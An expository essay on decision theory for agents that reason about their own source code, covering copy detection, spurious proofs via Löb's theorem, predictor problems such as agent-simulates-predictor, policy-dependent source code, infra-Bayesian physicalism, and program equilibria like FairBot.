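1. List every function without parameters that the world program calls.
2. For each function on the list, try to prove that it returns the same output as agent().
3. Put x in place of every call for which the proof succeeds, and leave the other calls alone. The result is W(x).
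4. Find an action p such that W("return q") ≤ W("return p") for every action q, and return p.

Nesov's variant with agent2() is a simple test. Suppose agent2() is the agent's code with the variables renamed. Step 1 lists agent() and agent2(), and a short proof shows, without running either program, that their outputs are equal. Step 3 then replaces both calls, and the agent takes one box.

The list contains a copy only if the world program calls that copy as a function. If a programmer wrote the predictor's code directly into the line that fills the opaque box, the list would contain only agent(), and the agent would take both boxes. gRR added the list after a reader asked how the agent would recognize the relevant calls in an obscured world program, and admitted it was only a first step.

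The search also has to end, so gRR suggested dividing the time for step 2 equally among the calls and passing on any time a quick proof leaves unused. If a world program made 998 irrelevant calls besides the agent and one real copy, the copy might get only a thousandth of the time, and the agent could fail to recognize it.

Slepnev raised a more basic objection. He thought gRR's agent was equivalent to one he had proposed earlier, which looks for any function F such that the theory proves world() = F(agent()), and then returns the action that maximizes F. This agent can't even be relied on in Newcomb's problem, because many functions satisfy the equation and it may find a wrong one first. One of them is the constant function F(a) = 1,000. Suppose the agent tries this function first, has enough time to find any proof that exists, and takes both boxes if the actions tie:

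1. Suppose the theory proves that world() = 1,000.
2. The agent adopts the constant function, finds a tie and returns 2.
3. The predictor has left the opaque box empty, so world() returns 1,000 and the equation is true.

The equation is then provable by Löb's theorem, and the agent gets 1,000. A function with F(1) = 0 and F(2) = 1,000 leads to the same result without a tie, and it makes taking both boxes look strictly better.

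gRR wondered whether the agent could try every order of searching and keep the order with the best result. gRR soon withdrew the idea, because the result would probably depend on the order in which the agent tried the orders.

Nesov replied to Slepnev that the agent needs a function simple enough to maximize, and that the wrong functions are the ones it can't maximize. He made an exception for cases like Slepnev's, where the agent loses control over the utility, and noted that the older method has the same problem. But this exception covers a lot, including even the useless function that ignores its argument and runs world(), since that function provably satisfies the equation and every action maximizes it.

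gRR's agent is more restricted than Slepnev's, because it considers only functions that come from putting x into the world program. In Newcomb's problem this excludes the constant 1,000, since x always replaces at least the visible call to agent(). However, step 3 can also replace a call that has nothing to do with the agent.

### An unrelated program that passes the test

In this world, the agent gets 10 for returning 2, and it gets another 1,000 if B() returns 1:

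```
def B():
    return 1

def world():
    bonus = 10 if agent() == 2 else 0
    return bonus + (1000 if B() == 1 else 0)
```

B() always returns 1, whatever the agent does. The agent should return 2 and get 1,010. But the two ways of placing x disagree:

| Candidate x | x replaces agent() only | x replaces agent() and B() |
|---|---|---|
| "return 1" | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| "return 2" | 1,010 | 10 |

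Let E be the sentence "agent() = B()", and suppose the agent has a halting oracle, so it can tell whether E has a proof.

1. Suppose E has a proof. The agent then puts x in place of both calls.
2. "Return 1" scores 1,000 and "return 2" scores 10, so the agent returns 1.
3. B() also returns 1, so E is true.
4. The theory can carry out steps 1 to 3 itself, so it proves "if E is provable then E". By Löb's theorem it proves E.

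The agent gets 1,000 instead of 1,010. Its theory is sound and E is true, but only because the agent treated B() as a copy. If E had no proof, the agent would not treat B() as a copy and would return 2, making E false. Both outcomes are consistent with the agent's code, but Löb's theorem implies that the worse one occurs. Limiting the length of the search prevents this only if the proof of E is longer than the limit allows.

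One possible repair is for the agent to check first whether the theory proves agent() ≠ B(), and to leave B() unchanged if it does. The self-fulfilling proof then helps the agent. If agent() ≠ B() is provable, the agent returns 2, which differs from B()'s output of 1. So the inequality is provable by Löb's theorem, and the agent gets 1,010. The repair doesn't rule out real copies with the same output, because a consistent theory can't prove that such a copy differs from the agent. But the agent's success still depends on the order of its checks.

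The older method gets the right answer here without looking for copies. The text of the programs is enough to prove that world() = 1,000 if agent() = 1 and world() = 1,010 if agent() = 2. With the diagonal rule and a sound theory, the agent therefore returns 2.

### Tests of identity

gRR's agent accepts a program as its copy if it can prove that their outputs are equal. One could instead compare the programs' text, or compare their actual outputs without asking for a proof. The three tests disagree about some simple cases:

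| Program in the world | Should x replace it? | Same text | Same output | Provably same output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's code with renamed variables | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, if the agent finds the proof |
| B(), if the agent returns 1 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A copy that subtracts its result from 3 | Yes, before the subtraction | No | No | No |

Comparing program text is too strict a way to find copies of the agent. In Newcomb's problem, if the predictor ran the agent's code with one variable renamed, the agent would not recognize the copy, so it would take both boxes and get $1,000 instead of $1,000,000. A comparison that ignored variable names would still miss a copy translated into another programming language.

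If the agent counts any program with the same output as a copy, it will also count coincidental matches such as B(). The test is also circular, because the agent must know its output to apply the test and must apply the test to choose its output. In the world with B(), an agent could return 1 and count B() as a copy, or return 2 and count it as unrelated, and either result would be consistent with the test. Comparing outputs on every possible input makes coincidences rarer, but a program without inputs has only one output to compare.

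Comparing outputs misses the case in the last row of the table. Suppose Newcomb's predictor runs a copy of the agent's code, subtracts the result from 3, and fills the opaque box if this gives 2. This is the original problem in a different notation, since the box is full exactly when the agent takes one box. But because the only actions are 1 and 2, the predictor's output always differs from the agent's, so gRR's agent would leave the predictor alone, take both boxes and get 1,000.

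Functional decision theory uses a more abstract test: whether two processes run the same algorithm. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill objects that this question has no objective answer. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that is identical except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. If the sign has its usual meaning abroad, the foreign calculator computes the negative of each sum. If people there write the sign in front of positive numbers, both calculators compute the same sums and differ only in notation.

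MacAskill argues that nothing about the calculators themselves determines which of these readings is correct. The same would be true of a predictor that simulates the agent. Functional decision theory recommends taking one box if the predictor's symbols are read so that it runs the agent's algorithm, and both boxes if they are read so that it runs a different one.

One reply is that both calculators depend on the same sum, whatever the minus sign means. If 2 + 2 were 5, the ordinary calculator would show 5 and the foreign one −5. A world function can use this dependence in the case of the predictor that subtracts from 3, by replacing the copied code with x and keeping the subtraction. W then has the same values as in the original problem, and the agent takes one box.

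This deals with the minus sign, but MacAskill's objection is broader. On most accounts of physical computation, a process runs an algorithm if one can map its physical states onto the algorithm's states. Many such mappings usually exist, so a process may run many algorithms at once. In MacAskill's example, some process in the US economy matches the agent's algorithm. If the agent supposed that its algorithm returned a different output, it would also have to suppose that the economy was different, and that change could affect the utility more than the boxes do.

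The agent could avoid the question by counting only its own physical process, such as one run on one computer. This is close to what causal decision theory does, and it doesn't require a theory of algorithms. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, x then replaces only the first call and both players get −5, which is a failure if judged by the payoff. Causal decision theorists would answer that the agent had no influence over its twin, so defecting was still the better act.

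### Near-copies and noisy copies

Exact copies are a special case. MacAskill considers whether functional decision theory could accept an algorithm that is similar enough to the agent's, and doubts that this would help. He also argues that any boundary between copies and other processes would make the theory's recommendations jump implausibly. If a physical process were made slightly more like a predictor at each step, at some point a tiny change would switch the recommendation from taking two boxes to taking one.

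A sudden switch isn't a problem in itself, because every method that maximizes utility changes its recommendation when two options tie. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, let s be the probability that the other player is a copy of the agent, and suppose that it is otherwise an unrelated program that defects. Then:

W("return cooperate") = 10s − 20(1 − s) = 30s − 20

W("return defect") = −5s − 5(1 − s) = −5

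The agent cooperates if s is greater than 1/2. At s = 1/2 both options are worth −5, so choosing wrongly near the boundary barely lowers the payoff. If the unrelated program cooperates instead, the boundary is at s = 0.4.

This calculation helps an agent that doesn't know whether it faces a copy. MacAskill's cases are harder because the agent may know every physical detail of a process and still have to decide whether the process counts as a copy. If there is no fact about whether it counts, s isn't the probability of anything.

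Some near-copies differ from the agent in a way that can be written exactly into the world function. Suppose the twin runs the agent's code but always defects on Sundays, and both programs receive the day of the week as an input. The two programs have different texts and may have different policies, but one can still put x in place of the shared code and keep the Sunday rule as part of the world. The best candidate then cooperates from Monday to Saturday and defects on Sunday. So the agent needs to know which part of the twin's behaviour follows from the shared code, not whether the twin is "really" a copy. Similarly, two people may reason identically about a simple game even though they would draw completely different pictures if asked.

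Near-copies can also differ in how long they search. Suppose both players use gRR's procedure, but one has a longer time limit. Each cooperates if it finds a proof that their outputs are equal, and defects otherwise. If only the player with the longer limit found a proof, it would cooperate while the other defected, and it would get −20. But then their outputs would differ, so it would have proved a false sentence, which is impossible in a sound theory. So either both find a proof and get 10, or neither does and they get −5.

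Physical copies also make mistakes. Suppose each player's output flips with probability 0.01, independently of the other's. If the players run the same program, their outputs match 98.02% of the time, so the agent can't prove that the outputs are equal. It has to compare the programs before the mistakes occur. If x replaces both programs and the mistakes stay in the world function, "return cooperate" has an expected value of about 9.80 and "return defect" about −4.90, so the independent mistakes hardly matter.

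They matter a great deal to an agent that uses them to learn what its actions are worth. A LessWrong reader had suggested adding a small chance of error to get rid of spurious proofs, since an agent that sometimes defects by accident can't be certain that it will cooperate. Suppose the agent intends to cooperate and calculates the expected payoff given each action:

- Given that it cooperates, the twin cooperates with probability 0.99, so the payoff is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 20 = 9.70.
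- Given that it defects by accident, the twin still cooperates with probability 0.99, so the payoff is 0.99 × 20 − 0.01 × 5 = 19.75.

Defecting looks better, as it does to a causal agent. If both players shared a single source of error, the twin would defect whenever the agent defected by accident, and the comparison would be 10 against −5. But another participant in the discussion objected that a world program that runs both players on the same random variable already shows where the copies are, and the agent would still have to find them in a world without that shared variable.

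### Methods that don't start by locating the agent

As Soares and Fallenstein noted, the older proof-searching method doesn't require locating the agent. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the theory proves that world() = 10 if agent() returns "cooperate" and world() = −5 if it returns "defect". It can also prove such implications when the world program does further calculations with the agent's output, such as subtracting it from 3. In principle, such an agent needs no marked interface with its world. One could give it a probability distribution over all programs and let it work out where it has influence, though someone would still have to specify the utility of each program.

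This method risks spurious implications. Taylor, in *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, calls the philosophical position behind it counterfactual nonrealism, the view that there is no fact about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. The implications are useful only while the agent is uncertain about its action. An observer with more computing power can work out the action, and then every implication about the alternatives becomes vacuously true. This makes it hard for one agent to judge whether another chose well.

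Taylor came to prefer a second approach, policy-dependent source code. A robot might read its own source code, A, take action X, and later ask what would have happened if it had taken Y. If it keeps its code fixed, it has to imagine A returning Y, which is logically impossible. Taylor answers that a robot with a different policy would have had different code, so it would have read something other than A. What the robot sees at one time can therefore depend on its whole policy, including what it would do later.

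On this view, a proof that A returns X is harmless. When the robot considers taking Y, it supposes that its code isn't A, so the proof doesn't apply. Taylor concludes that the diagonal rule is unnecessary. The world function is safe for much the same reason.

But Taylor considers what else would have been different if the robot's code were different, instead of inserting the new program at a marked place and keeping everything else fixed. The programmers must have written different code, and something must have led them to do so. The supposed change spreads backwards in time, so a twin from the same production line would presumably have different code too, without the robot having to declare the twin a copy.

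A commenter argued that these changes could spread too far. Suppose an agent has faced the five-and-ten problem many times and always got 10 for going left. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine a world whose history produced an agent that goes right despite this experience. That world might be very different from the real one, and the agent might get 100 there for going right. In the commenter's example, about a tenth of these imagined worlds are much richer than the real one. Each time the agent has gone left often enough, one of the richer worlds makes going right look attractive, so it can't learn to go left more than about 90% of the time.

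Taylor agreed that this was a problem but thought that keeping the code fixed was worse, because it is easier to imagine that an agent that goes right isn't a perfect maximizer than to imagine a perfect maximizer choosing the smaller amount. The commenter then found the approach more plausible, but still expected it to fail in the way the example described. Taylor didn't claim to have a finished theory, and the approach doesn't fully determine which alternative code the agent should imagine. The world function avoids the strange worlds by changing only the program, but this requires knowing where the program is in the world.

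In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel treat the agent's location as something to calculate. They start from a weakness of agents that describe the world in terms of their own actions and observations. The laws of physics don't mention any particular agent's camera, so such an agent needs extra "bridge rules" to connect physics to what it sees. These rules are complicated and give the agent's viewpoint a special status. For example, if someone throws a towel over the camera, all its pixels turn black. To the agent this is a very simple event, so it may take seriously the idea that the laws of physics change whenever it happens.

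Kosoy and Appel instead use hypotheses that each cover both the state of the physical universe and the results of computations. A calculation called the bridge transform then determines which computations the universe is running. Ogren (2025), in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, gives the example of 7 × 9. If the universe contains a working calculator on which someone has entered 7 × 9, any answer other than 63 would conflict with the physical facts, so the universe is running this computation. The universe isn't running it if nothing in the universe depends on the answer.

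In a simplified version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, the agent's hypothesis allows two cases:

- The agent's program returns "cooperate", and both players cooperate.
- The agent's program returns "defect", and both players defect.

The physical facts depend on the program's output, so the universe is running the program. The agent evaluates cooperating by keeping only the first case, which has a payoff of 10, and evaluates defecting by keeping only the second, which has a payoff of −5. It therefore cooperates, without needing to be told which player it is. If the other player were an unrelated program that always cooperates, defecting would have a payoff of 20, and the agent would defect.

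The full theory uses sets of probability distributions and judges each policy by its worst expected result over the set. It needs sets because an agent with a single distribution would conclude, more or less, that every program is always running. The agent can meaningfully ask whether the universe runs a program only if it is uncertain about the program's output in a way that one distribution can't express.

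Kosoy describes the method in plainer terms in an interview, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022). The agent knows its own source code and searches a hypothetical universe for places where it is running. The agent expects to see whatever inputs the code receives there. If the code isn't running anywhere, the agent can more or less ignore that universe. When Filan asked about a program that runs in two places, Kosoy saw a connection but didn't think it very important, because infra-Bayesian agents can already deal with predictors without the physicalist part.

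A method that calculates the agent's location by finding every place its code runs still needs a rule about which copies matter, because it could find too many. For example, someone might run the agent's program with memories of events that never happened. Kosoy and Appel don't want the agent to take responsibility for what it does in such a run, because an agent can't learn from experience unless it trusts its memory. They therefore count a history only if the universe has also run the agent's program on every earlier part of it.

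The original bridge transform has a more serious limitation, the monotonicity principle. The transform's hypotheses always leave open the possibility that every computation is running, so an agent that plans for the worst case gains nothing by preventing a computation it dislikes. In a later review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, one of its authors called the apparent conflict between this principle and human preferences the strongest objection to the theory, and reported little progress on the theory's open problems. Ogren removes this limitation with a "conservative" bridge transform, which starts from the possibilities in which as few computations as possible are running.

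The bridge transform also offers an answer to MacAskill's calculator example. Both displays depend on the result of the same sum, so both machines run that computation, whatever the minus sign means. But the transform takes the connection between computations and physical facts from the agent's hypothesis, so two agents with the same source code in the same universe could start with different hypotheses and disagree about where that code is running.

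## Predictors and opponents that reason about the agent's code

A predictor that runs the agent's program contains another copy of it, and x can replace that copy. Other predictors rely on statistics, reputation or a proof instead. Writing W for a world with one of these requires knowing what the predictor would have predicted about a different program.

### Predictors that are sometimes wrong

In Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is equally accurate about every program, taking only the opaque box has a higher expected payoff if the accuracy is above 0.5005. This threshold is low only because the transparent box holds $1,000, while the opaque box can hold $1,000,000. If the transparent box held $500,000, the accuracy would have to be above 0.75.

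Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own programmers, who can predict its move with 90% accuracy. They also describe an opponent who makes the same move as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite move otherwise. In their version of the game, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Against this opponent, the expected payoff is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 for cooperating and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 for defecting. If the opponent matched the agent only 70% of the time, cooperating would yield 1.4 and defecting 1.6, so the best program would defect.

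These calculations assume that the accuracy stays the same whichever program runs. Suppose instead that the predictor looks only at which company built the agent. Nine out of ten agents from company A take one box, nine out of ten from company B take both, and the predictor fills the opaque box for company A's agents. It is right 90% of the time, as before. But installing a different program in an agent from company A doesn't change who built it:

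| Agent built by | W("return 1") | W("return 2") |
|---|---|---|
| Company A | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |
| Company B | 0 | 1,000 |

The best program now takes both boxes. A 90% accuracy record fits both kinds of predictor, so whoever writes W has to decide between them on other grounds, which can be difficult. Under Taylor's policy-dependent source code, for instance, a different program suggests different programmers and possibly a different company.

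A predictor can also mix the two methods, running the agent's program with probability c and going by the company otherwise. Changing the program from "return 2" to "return 1" then gains 1,000,000c on average and loses 1,000, so taking one box is better when c is above 0.001. The predictor's overall accuracy doesn't affect this threshold.

The predictor's accuracy may also differ between programs. If it is right with probability p₁ about a program that takes one box and p₂ about a program that takes both, taking one box is better when p₁ + p₂ is above 1.001. A predictor that expects everyone to take both boxes is always right about "return 2", but the sum is 1, so the best program takes both. In all these cases, two programs with the same output get the same prediction, which is no longer true when the predictor has to understand the code.

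### A predictor that needs a proof

In April 2010 Gary Drescher proposed a problem known as "agent simulates predictor", which Slepnev (2011) presented in *Example decision theory problem*. The agent has enough computing power to simulate the predictor. The predictor can't simulate the agent, so it reasons about the agent's code in general terms. Here is one way to write this as a program:

```
def predictor():
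    go through all proofs of up to N symbols, shortest first:
        if one proves agent() == 1: return 1
        if one proves agent() == 2: return 2
    return 2

def world():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 1000000 if predictor() == 1 else 0
    return box2 + (box1 if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

A reader of Slepnev's post complained that the problem didn't specify what happens when the predictor finds no proof. In this version, the opaque box stays empty.

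To get W(x), one puts x in place of the agent both in world() and in the sentences that the predictor tries to prove.

| Program x | What the predictor proves | W(x) |
|---|---|---|
| "return 1" | x takes one box | 1,000,000 |
| "return 2" | x takes both boxes | 1,000 |
| A long search that ends in 1 | Nothing | 0 |
| A long search that ends in 2 | Nothing | 1,000 |

Suppose the agent's candidates are "return 1" and "return 2". The agent first spends a long time looking for a proof that some best candidate returns 2. It finds none, then proves that some best candidate returns 1, and returns 1. To predict this, the predictor has to prove that the first search fails. A record of the search would prove it, but the record is longer than the predictor's limit of N symbols. The predictor can't use the shorter argument that the search fails because no best candidate returns 2, since that argument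 assumes that the theory is consistent, which the theory can't prove. If the predictor finds no other proof within its limit, it leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent takes that box alone and gets 0.

The agent ranked the candidates correctly, since "Return 1" would have earned 1,000,000. But the agent only copied that program's output, and in this world the payoff also depends on how a program arrives at its output. Once the agent has become too hard to predict, it would do better to take both boxes and get 1,000.

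The agent in Drescher's problem gets only the 1,000. It simulates the predictor, finds out what is in the box, and treats the contents as independent of its choice, so taking both boxes looks better by 1,000 whatever the box contains. The predictor can work this out from a general description of the agent, and it therefore leaves the box empty.

Another of Slepnev's readers suggested that the agent simulate the predictor twice, once facing a version of the agent that takes both boxes and once facing a version that takes one box "for whatever reason". The second version does better, so the agent would take one box. This amounts to comparing candidate programs and has the same flaw as impersonation, because the predictor has to reason about the agent that runs both simulations, not the simpler version that does well in one of them.

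### Making the decision easier to prove

If the agent decided quickly without simulating the predictor, as Nesov suggests, the predictor would have less to work through, but the agent might have to be very quick. A commenter on *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* points out that the obvious way to prove what a program returns is to write out the machine's memory after every step. After T steps the memory may hold about T symbols, so the proof can need about T² symbols, which could mean a million symbols for a search of a thousand steps.

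The agent would also have to know how quickly it must decide. Working this out takes time, and the predictor has to follow that reasoning too. In worlds without a predictor, a hasty agent may make worse decisions.

A long search doesn't always make an agent hard to predict. A program that searches for exactly a billion steps, ignores whatever it has found, and returns 1 gets 1,000,000, because a short proof shows that the loop ends and that the last line returns 1. The agent in the table is hard to predict because its output depends on what its search finds. In principle, an agent could find a long proof in favour of two boxes, realize that agents that act on such proofs get at most 1,000, and disregard the proof. But the proof-searching agents described so far have no rule that allows this.

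The order of the search also matters. Suppose the agent first looks for a proof that some best candidate returns 1, and returns 1 as soon as it finds one. The predictor can then show that the search succeeds by writing down the proof the agent will find, which may be far shorter than a record of the search. If this fits into N symbols, the agent gets 1,000,000. If the agent first looks for a proof that some best candidate returns 2, the predictor must prove that this search fails, which can require a much longer proof. So two agents with the same candidates, theory and final output can get different payoffs, one 1,000,000 and the other 0.

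The older agent, which looks for proofs that an action implies an outcome, may be able to use Löb's theorem. Suppose the predictor looks only for a proof that the agent takes one box, and the agent returns 1 (takes one box) as soon as it finds a short proof that doing so yields 1,000,000. Löb's theorem might then apply to the sentence "the agent takes one box and gets 1,000,000".

1. Suppose X has a short proof.
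2. The agent finds a proof that one box yields 1,000,000, so it takes one box.
3. The predictor finds a proof that the agent takes one box, so it fills the box.
4. X is therefore true.

A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length then gives X a short proof, as long as the limits aren't too tight. This time the self-fulfilling proof helps the agent. But the proof wouldn't exist if the agent looked for a payoff of 1,001,000 first, because from X the agent could also prove the vacuous implication that taking both boxes yields 1,001,000. It would then take both boxes, making X false.

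*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* separates computing power from strength of axioms. Its stronger theory is ZFC, which can prove that Peano arithmetic is sound. The post considers an older agent that tries the highest payoffs first, in two situations:

- The predictor searches all proofs in Peano arithmetic, and the agent searches ZFC proofs up to a fixed length. The agent can prove that it takes one box exactly when the predictor can prove that it does. It therefore proves that one box yields 1,000,000, takes it, and finds it full.
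- The predictor searches ZFC proofs up to a fixed length, and the agent searches all proofs in Peano arithmetic. If the predictor fills the box, the agent can verify this and prove that both boxes yield 1,001,000. If the predictor leaves it empty, the agent can prove that both boxes yield 1,000 and nothing better. It takes both boxes either way. The predictor proves this and leaves the box empty.

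One could defend taking both boxes in the second situation, because the agent's theory doesn't prove that the predictor's theory is consistent. But the post's discussion describes it as worrying that the agent can prove that taking one box yields 0 and can't prove that it yields 1,000,000.

An agent that compares candidate programs does better in the second situation. It can prove in Peano arithmetic that W("return 1") = 1,000,000 and W("return 2") = 1,000 by following the predictor's short searches about these two programs. Impersonation works here because the predictor knows that Peano arithmetic is sound. The predictor can therefore conclude, without a record of the agent's search, that the agent never proves the false sentence about 2. It then proves that the agent takes one box, and the predictor fills that box.

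### Becoming the best program

The predictor in *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem* can reliably predict only algorithms below a certain level of complexity. If it leaves the box empty for every more complex program, a complex agent can't earn the 1,000,000 by changing the order of its search, because only a simpler program can earn it.

The agent could replace its own code with "return 1". If the predictor reads the code afterwards, it finds the best candidate program, and the agent gets 1,000,000. If the predictor has already read the original code, it has to prove that this code will eventually turn itself into "return 1", which may be as hard as predicting the original decision. "Return 1" also can't handle the next problem, so the agent should replace only the part of its code that deals with this one.

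Soares and Fallenstein show that an agent may not even want to make such a change. In a variation of their virus problem, the researcher steals the agent's original code before the agent can modify itself. The agent would do better to become a program that refuses all demands, because the researcher could foresee this from the stolen code and would never release the virus. But a causal agent regards the researcher's prediction as independent of what it does now. If it is sure that the researcher will predict payment, it would pay up to $49 million to avoid a modification that makes it refuse. A causal agent that can modify itself therefore does well only in problems that begin after the modification. The world function avoids this mistake if x also replaces the agent in the researcher's prediction.

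It is debatable whether "agent simulates predictor" is a fair problem, since the payoff depends on more than the agent's output. An agent can win it by reasoning in a way that a weaker predictor can follow, which is useful in other worlds too, whereas in the world that rewards choosing alphabetically, an agent can win only if it stops trying to maximize utility. A commenter on *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem* suggests calling a problem fair if it captures some aspect of a real problem, and believes that Drescher distilled this one from a problem about bargaining.

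### Bargaining with someone who expects to be predicted

Soares and Fallenstein describe a bargaining game, which they credit to Slepnev. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets that many dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. One player is an updateless agent that can fully simulate the other, who is human. The human knows only that the agent is a very good predictor. She decides that if she writes 9, the agent will foresee it and write 1, so she writes 9, and the agent does write 1.

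Soares and Fallenstein find it uncomfortable that the better predictor gets the smaller share. Always writing 5 to deter exploitation wouldn't help the agent here, because the human in the story hasn't studied its program. She would write 9 whichever program it ran, so W("return 5") = 0 and W("return 1") = 1. She bases her prediction on a reputation, much as the earlier predictor relied on a company's name.

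If she does read the program and chooses her best reply, the ranking changes. The agent can work out her number m by simulation, so its program can take m as an input. The policy "return 10 − m" is a best reply to every number she could write, but it does badly when she can read it, because she can write 9 and leave the agent 1. "Always return 5" gets 5, because her best reply is 5, and "always return 9" gets 9.

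One reply to Soares and Fallenstein is that the agent is harmed by the opponent's knowledge of its policy, not by its own prediction of the opponent, and that any policy can be a liability once an opponent knows it. In Chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses, removing your own steering wheel can help. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing at random helps.

Random choice can help in the number game too. Suppose the agent responds to a 9 from the human by writing 1 with probability 0.55 and 5 otherwise. She gets 9 × 0.55 = $4.95 on average, which is less than the $5 she could have by writing 5. If she writes 6, the agent can write 4 with probability 0.83, which gives her $4.98 on average. With similar probabilities for 7, 8 and 10, writing 5 is her best choice. This policy is less drastic than always writing 5, because the agent still gets $0.55 on average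 from someone who writes 9 regardless, compared with $1 for an agent that always gives way.

The reply is right that the agent's predictive power doesn't cause the trouble, but both players can use these methods. If both commit to 9, both get nothing. W determines the best commitment only if it specifies how the other player would respond to it.

### Two searches for a best program

The response is harder to specify when the other player is also looking for its best program. Consider an asymmetric prisoner's dilemma in which the first player returns x and the second returns y, each either 0 or 1. The first player's utility is 9y − x and the second's is 10x − y. Returning 1 lowers a player's own utility by 1 and raises the other player's by 9 or 10, so both prefer that both return 1 rather than 0.

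The players aren't exact copies, because their utility functions differ. One can still try to treat them as a single program that receives "first" or "second" as its input, as with Dai's two copies. That leaves four policies:

| Output as first player | Output as second player | First player's utility | Second player's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 9 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 10 |
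| 1 | 1 | 8 | 9 |

The first player's best policy is in the second row, where the first player returns 0. The second player's best policy is in the third row, where the second player returns 0. If each follows its own best policy, both get 0. Dai's copies avoided this because they had the same utility function and agreed on the ranking.

Now each program can run the other before it acts. If the opponent is "return 1", the first player's best program is "return 0", which gets 9. If the opponent is "return whatever the other program returns", the first player's best program is "return 1", which gets 8. So neither player can rank its programs until it knows the other's program. The world function has become two functions, W₁(p, q) and W₂(p, q). Each player controls one of the variables and wants to maximize a different function.

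Game theory replaces the maximum with an equilibrium, a pair of programs such that neither player can gain by changing only its own. "Return 0" against "return 0" is an equilibrium, but a poor one. If one program copies its opponent, the other player does best by returning 1. That outcome seems better, but it is not an equilibrium, because the copier could gain by switching to "return 0". If both programs copy, each runs the other in an endless loop and neither returns anything.

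### Programs that read or run each other

In a program game, the players submit programs, and each program receives the source code of the others and returns an action. An equilibrium of this game is called a program equilibrium. Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) introduced this concept and proved that the players can reach any payoffs in equilibrium that some combination of independently chosen strategies produces, as long as each player gets at least its minimax payoff, the most it can secure when the others try to minimize its payoff. In the asymmetric dilemma both minimax payoffs are 0, so utilities of 8 and 9 are possible in equilibrium.

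Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, illustrate the method with CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit CliqueBot in the asymmetric dilemma, where action 1 is cooperation, they get payoffs of 8 and 9. If one player submits anything else, the other player's CliqueBot defects, and the player who deviated gets at most 0. The equilibrium is fragile because two slightly different versions of CliqueBot defect against each other.

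A more robust program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates. Let C be the sentence "both FairBots cooperate". If C has a proof, each FairBot can find a proof that the other cooperates, so both do, and C is true. By Löb's theorem, C is provable, so they cooperate even if their texts differ. Cooper and colleagues point out that FairBot is little use against a program it can't analyse, such as a large neural network. FairBot defects against such a program even if it would cooperate, much as the predictor in "agent simulates predictor" penalises an agent for its long search.

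A program can simulate its opponent without understanding the opponent's code, but the simulation has to end. In 2019 Oesterheld proposed a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and does what the opponent did in the simulation. When two such programs meet, each simulation has probability ε of being the last, so a chain contains 1/ε runs on average, or 20 if ε is 0.05. The last run cooperates and the others copy it, so both players cooperate with certainty. In the asymmetric dilemma, a first player that always returned 0 against this program would get 9 × 0.05 = 0.45 on average instead of 8.

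With three players, each run may have to simulate two others. At ε = 0.05, every simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average, which makes more than 600 at the tenth level, and the process may never end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by controlling the random numbers that the simulated programs receive:

1. Each program gets a sequence of random numbers and counts how many come before the first one below ε.
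2. If the count is zero, it chooses an action immediately.
3. Otherwise it simulates all the programs, including itself, on the same sequence with one or more numbers removed from the front. The simulated programs get smaller counts, so the nesting has to stop.
4. It treats the results as the history of a repeated game and responds to them, for example by punishing whoever defected first.

The programs halt with probability 1, but the number of simulations multiplies at each level. If at least two of the programs use an ε below 1/2, the expected running time is infinite unless the programs store and reuse their results.

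If all players receive the same random sequence, programs of this kind can reach any feasible payoffs that give each player more than its minimax. Without a shared sequence, they can't reach all of these payoffs. Cooper and colleagues give the example of three pirates dividing 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A lone defector gets 14 and the others get nothing, but if two pirates hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9. Suppose the first pirate's program defects with probability 3/4. The other two programs detect this only in their own separate simulations, so both hire a lawyer at most 9/16 of the time, and the first pirate averages 10.75. If they respond by defecting themselves, he averages about 10.66. Either way, he gets more than the 10 he would get by cooperating, so the agreement breaks down.

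Cooper and colleagues prove that simulation-based programs can't reach all the payoffs in Tennenholtz's theorem without shared randomness, and they leave open exactly which equilibria are possible without it. The programs don't need shared randomness when each player's utility is a sum of terms that each depend on one player's action, as in the asymmetric dilemma. In such games, the programs can reach all payoffs above the minimax that independent strategies can produce.

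A player still has to choose among the equilibria. In the number game both minimax payoffs are 0, so by Tennenholtz's theorem every division of the ten dollars is a program equilibrium, including those that give one player everything. If one player submits a program that demands 9 dollars and the other submits one that demands 5, both get nothing.

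## Whether the best program's output is the right act

A world function ranks programs, but an agent that is already running has to choose an act. The proposal gets from one to the other by having the agent return what the best program would return. Written out as an argument, the step is:

1. No candidate program has a higher value of W than x*.
2. The program with the highest value of W is the best program for the agent to be.
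3. In any situation, an agent ought to do what the best program for it to be would do there.
4. In the agent's present situation, x* returns a.
5. Therefore the agent ought to do a.

Given W and C, premises 1 and 4 are matters of calculation. Premise 2 assumes that W measures success correctly. Premise 3 is a claim about rationality, and no theorem about W can establish it. Philosophers have argued about it for decades, usually in terms of dispositions (settled tendencies to act in certain ways) rather than programs.

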